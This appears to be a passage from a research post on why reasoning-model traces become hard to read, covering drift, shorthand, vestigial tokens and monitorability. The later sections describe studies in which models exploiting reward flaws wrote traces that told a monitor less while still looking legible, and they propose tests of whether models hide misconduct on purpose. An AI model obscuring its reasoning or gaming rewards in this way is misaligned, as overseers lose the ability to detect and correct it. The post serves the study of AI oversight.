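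Experiments have given mixed results on whether making reasoning more readable lowers performance. DeepSeek found that rewarding consistent use of one language made traces more readable but slightly lowered performance. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) added a reward for reasoning that affects the model's answer and leads another reader to the same answer. Both properties improved, and accuracy did not fall.

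### Useful shorthand, or leftovers?

An unusual style can also spread because it helps the model solve problems, like the private shorthand in the earlier example. Abbreviations, for instance, might save tokens and let a model fit more reasoning under a token cap.

*The unintelligibility is ours* examined whether shorthand saved tokens in DeepSeek V3.2, which DeepSeek trained with a length penalty. On puzzles about the order of events named after animals, the model dropped verbs from its sentences as the trace went on. It also shortened "Dog" to "Dg", which uses two tokens instead of one. One passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 with the words written out.

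The post argues that the model was imitating people's hurried notes. It cites as evidence a trace with a wrong Chinese character that sounds like the right one, a typical mistake when typing on a phonetic keyboard. A few passages cannot rule out useful shorthand in other models, but they show that text can look compressed without saving anything.

The reasoning of OpenAI's o3 includes phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", which are harder to explain as human shorthand. OpenAI found that some words changed meaning during o3's capability training, before any safety training. In the discussion of the post on shorthand, a researcher who had studied these traces said that the repetitive phrases came almost entirely from the later safety training. An answer-only reward may explain the shifts in meaning but not the most garbled text.

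Other odd text may be left over from earlier in training. Biddulph, in *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, suggests that many reasoning patterns are remnants that the model does not use to reach its answer. They can persist because the shared advantage rewards every token of a correct response. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (2026) found that unreliable tokens in correct traces kept receiving credit this way. In an artificial task, giving each step its own credit worked better than sharing it, and the difference grew with longer traces and smaller groups. Long responses therefore make it easier for useless text to survive training.

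Jose favours a version of this idea in which the odd words contain no reasoning but help the model move to its next step. This would explain why cutting the trace lowered accuracy even though illegible traces did no better than clear ones. But without a comparison with clear traces, we can't tell whether the drop in accuracy depended on the odd words.

### Readable traces that reveal little

A trace can be easy to read and still not show how the model reached its answer. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) therefore measure both legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the trace contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. The frontier models they tested did well overall.

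*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each step of a trace changes the chance of a right answer. Even a model fine-tuned to identify the steps that mattered could only partly do so from the text, and it did worse on correct responses than on incorrect ones.

Training can widen the gap between a model's reasoning trace and its behavior. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained models in three settings where the reward had a flaw the model could exploit. With the task reward alone, traces became less informative to a monitor in two of the settings. When the reward also included the monitor's verdict, the decline was larger and occurred in all three. A judge model still rated the traces as almost perfectly legible.

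Anwar and colleagues call both results obfuscation, but the incentives differed. Under the task reward alone, nothing rewarded a connection between the trace and the answer, so the connection could weaken even though misleading the monitor brought no benefit. When the reward also depended on the monitor's verdict, a misleading trace received a higher reward than an open one with the same output, which made strategic obfuscation possible. Adding a reward for traces that help to predict the output largely kept the traces informative, so the decline is not inevitable.

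### What would be evidence of a strategy?

An opaque trace is not evidence that a model is trying to hide its reasoning from readers, because drift, shorthand and leftovers can all make a trace opaque when nobody reads it. Jose found more illegible text on harder questions, as one would expect if models were hiding errors. That pattern isn't enough evidence either, because Sullivan and Koller's account also predicts more drift on tasks that are new to the model.

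A better test of whether the opacity depends on the reader would be to train the same model twice with the same verifier and let a reader's verdict affect the reward in only one run. If traces became harder to follow only in that run, and mainly where they contained something the reader would penalize, the reader's mistakes would be the likely cause. Rewriting those passages in plain language should then help the reader find more errors. If drift were the cause, traces should become harder to follow in both runs, in right and wrong steps alike.

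Højmark and colleagues' method of giving two copies of a model different beliefs could help test whether a model writes obscurely on purpose. One copy would learn that people read its traces, and the other that nobody does. If only the copy that expected readers wrote obscurely about its own misconduct, that would be strong evidence of intent. To do this on purpose, the model would also need to control how it writes its reasoning, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that reasoning models find this difficult.
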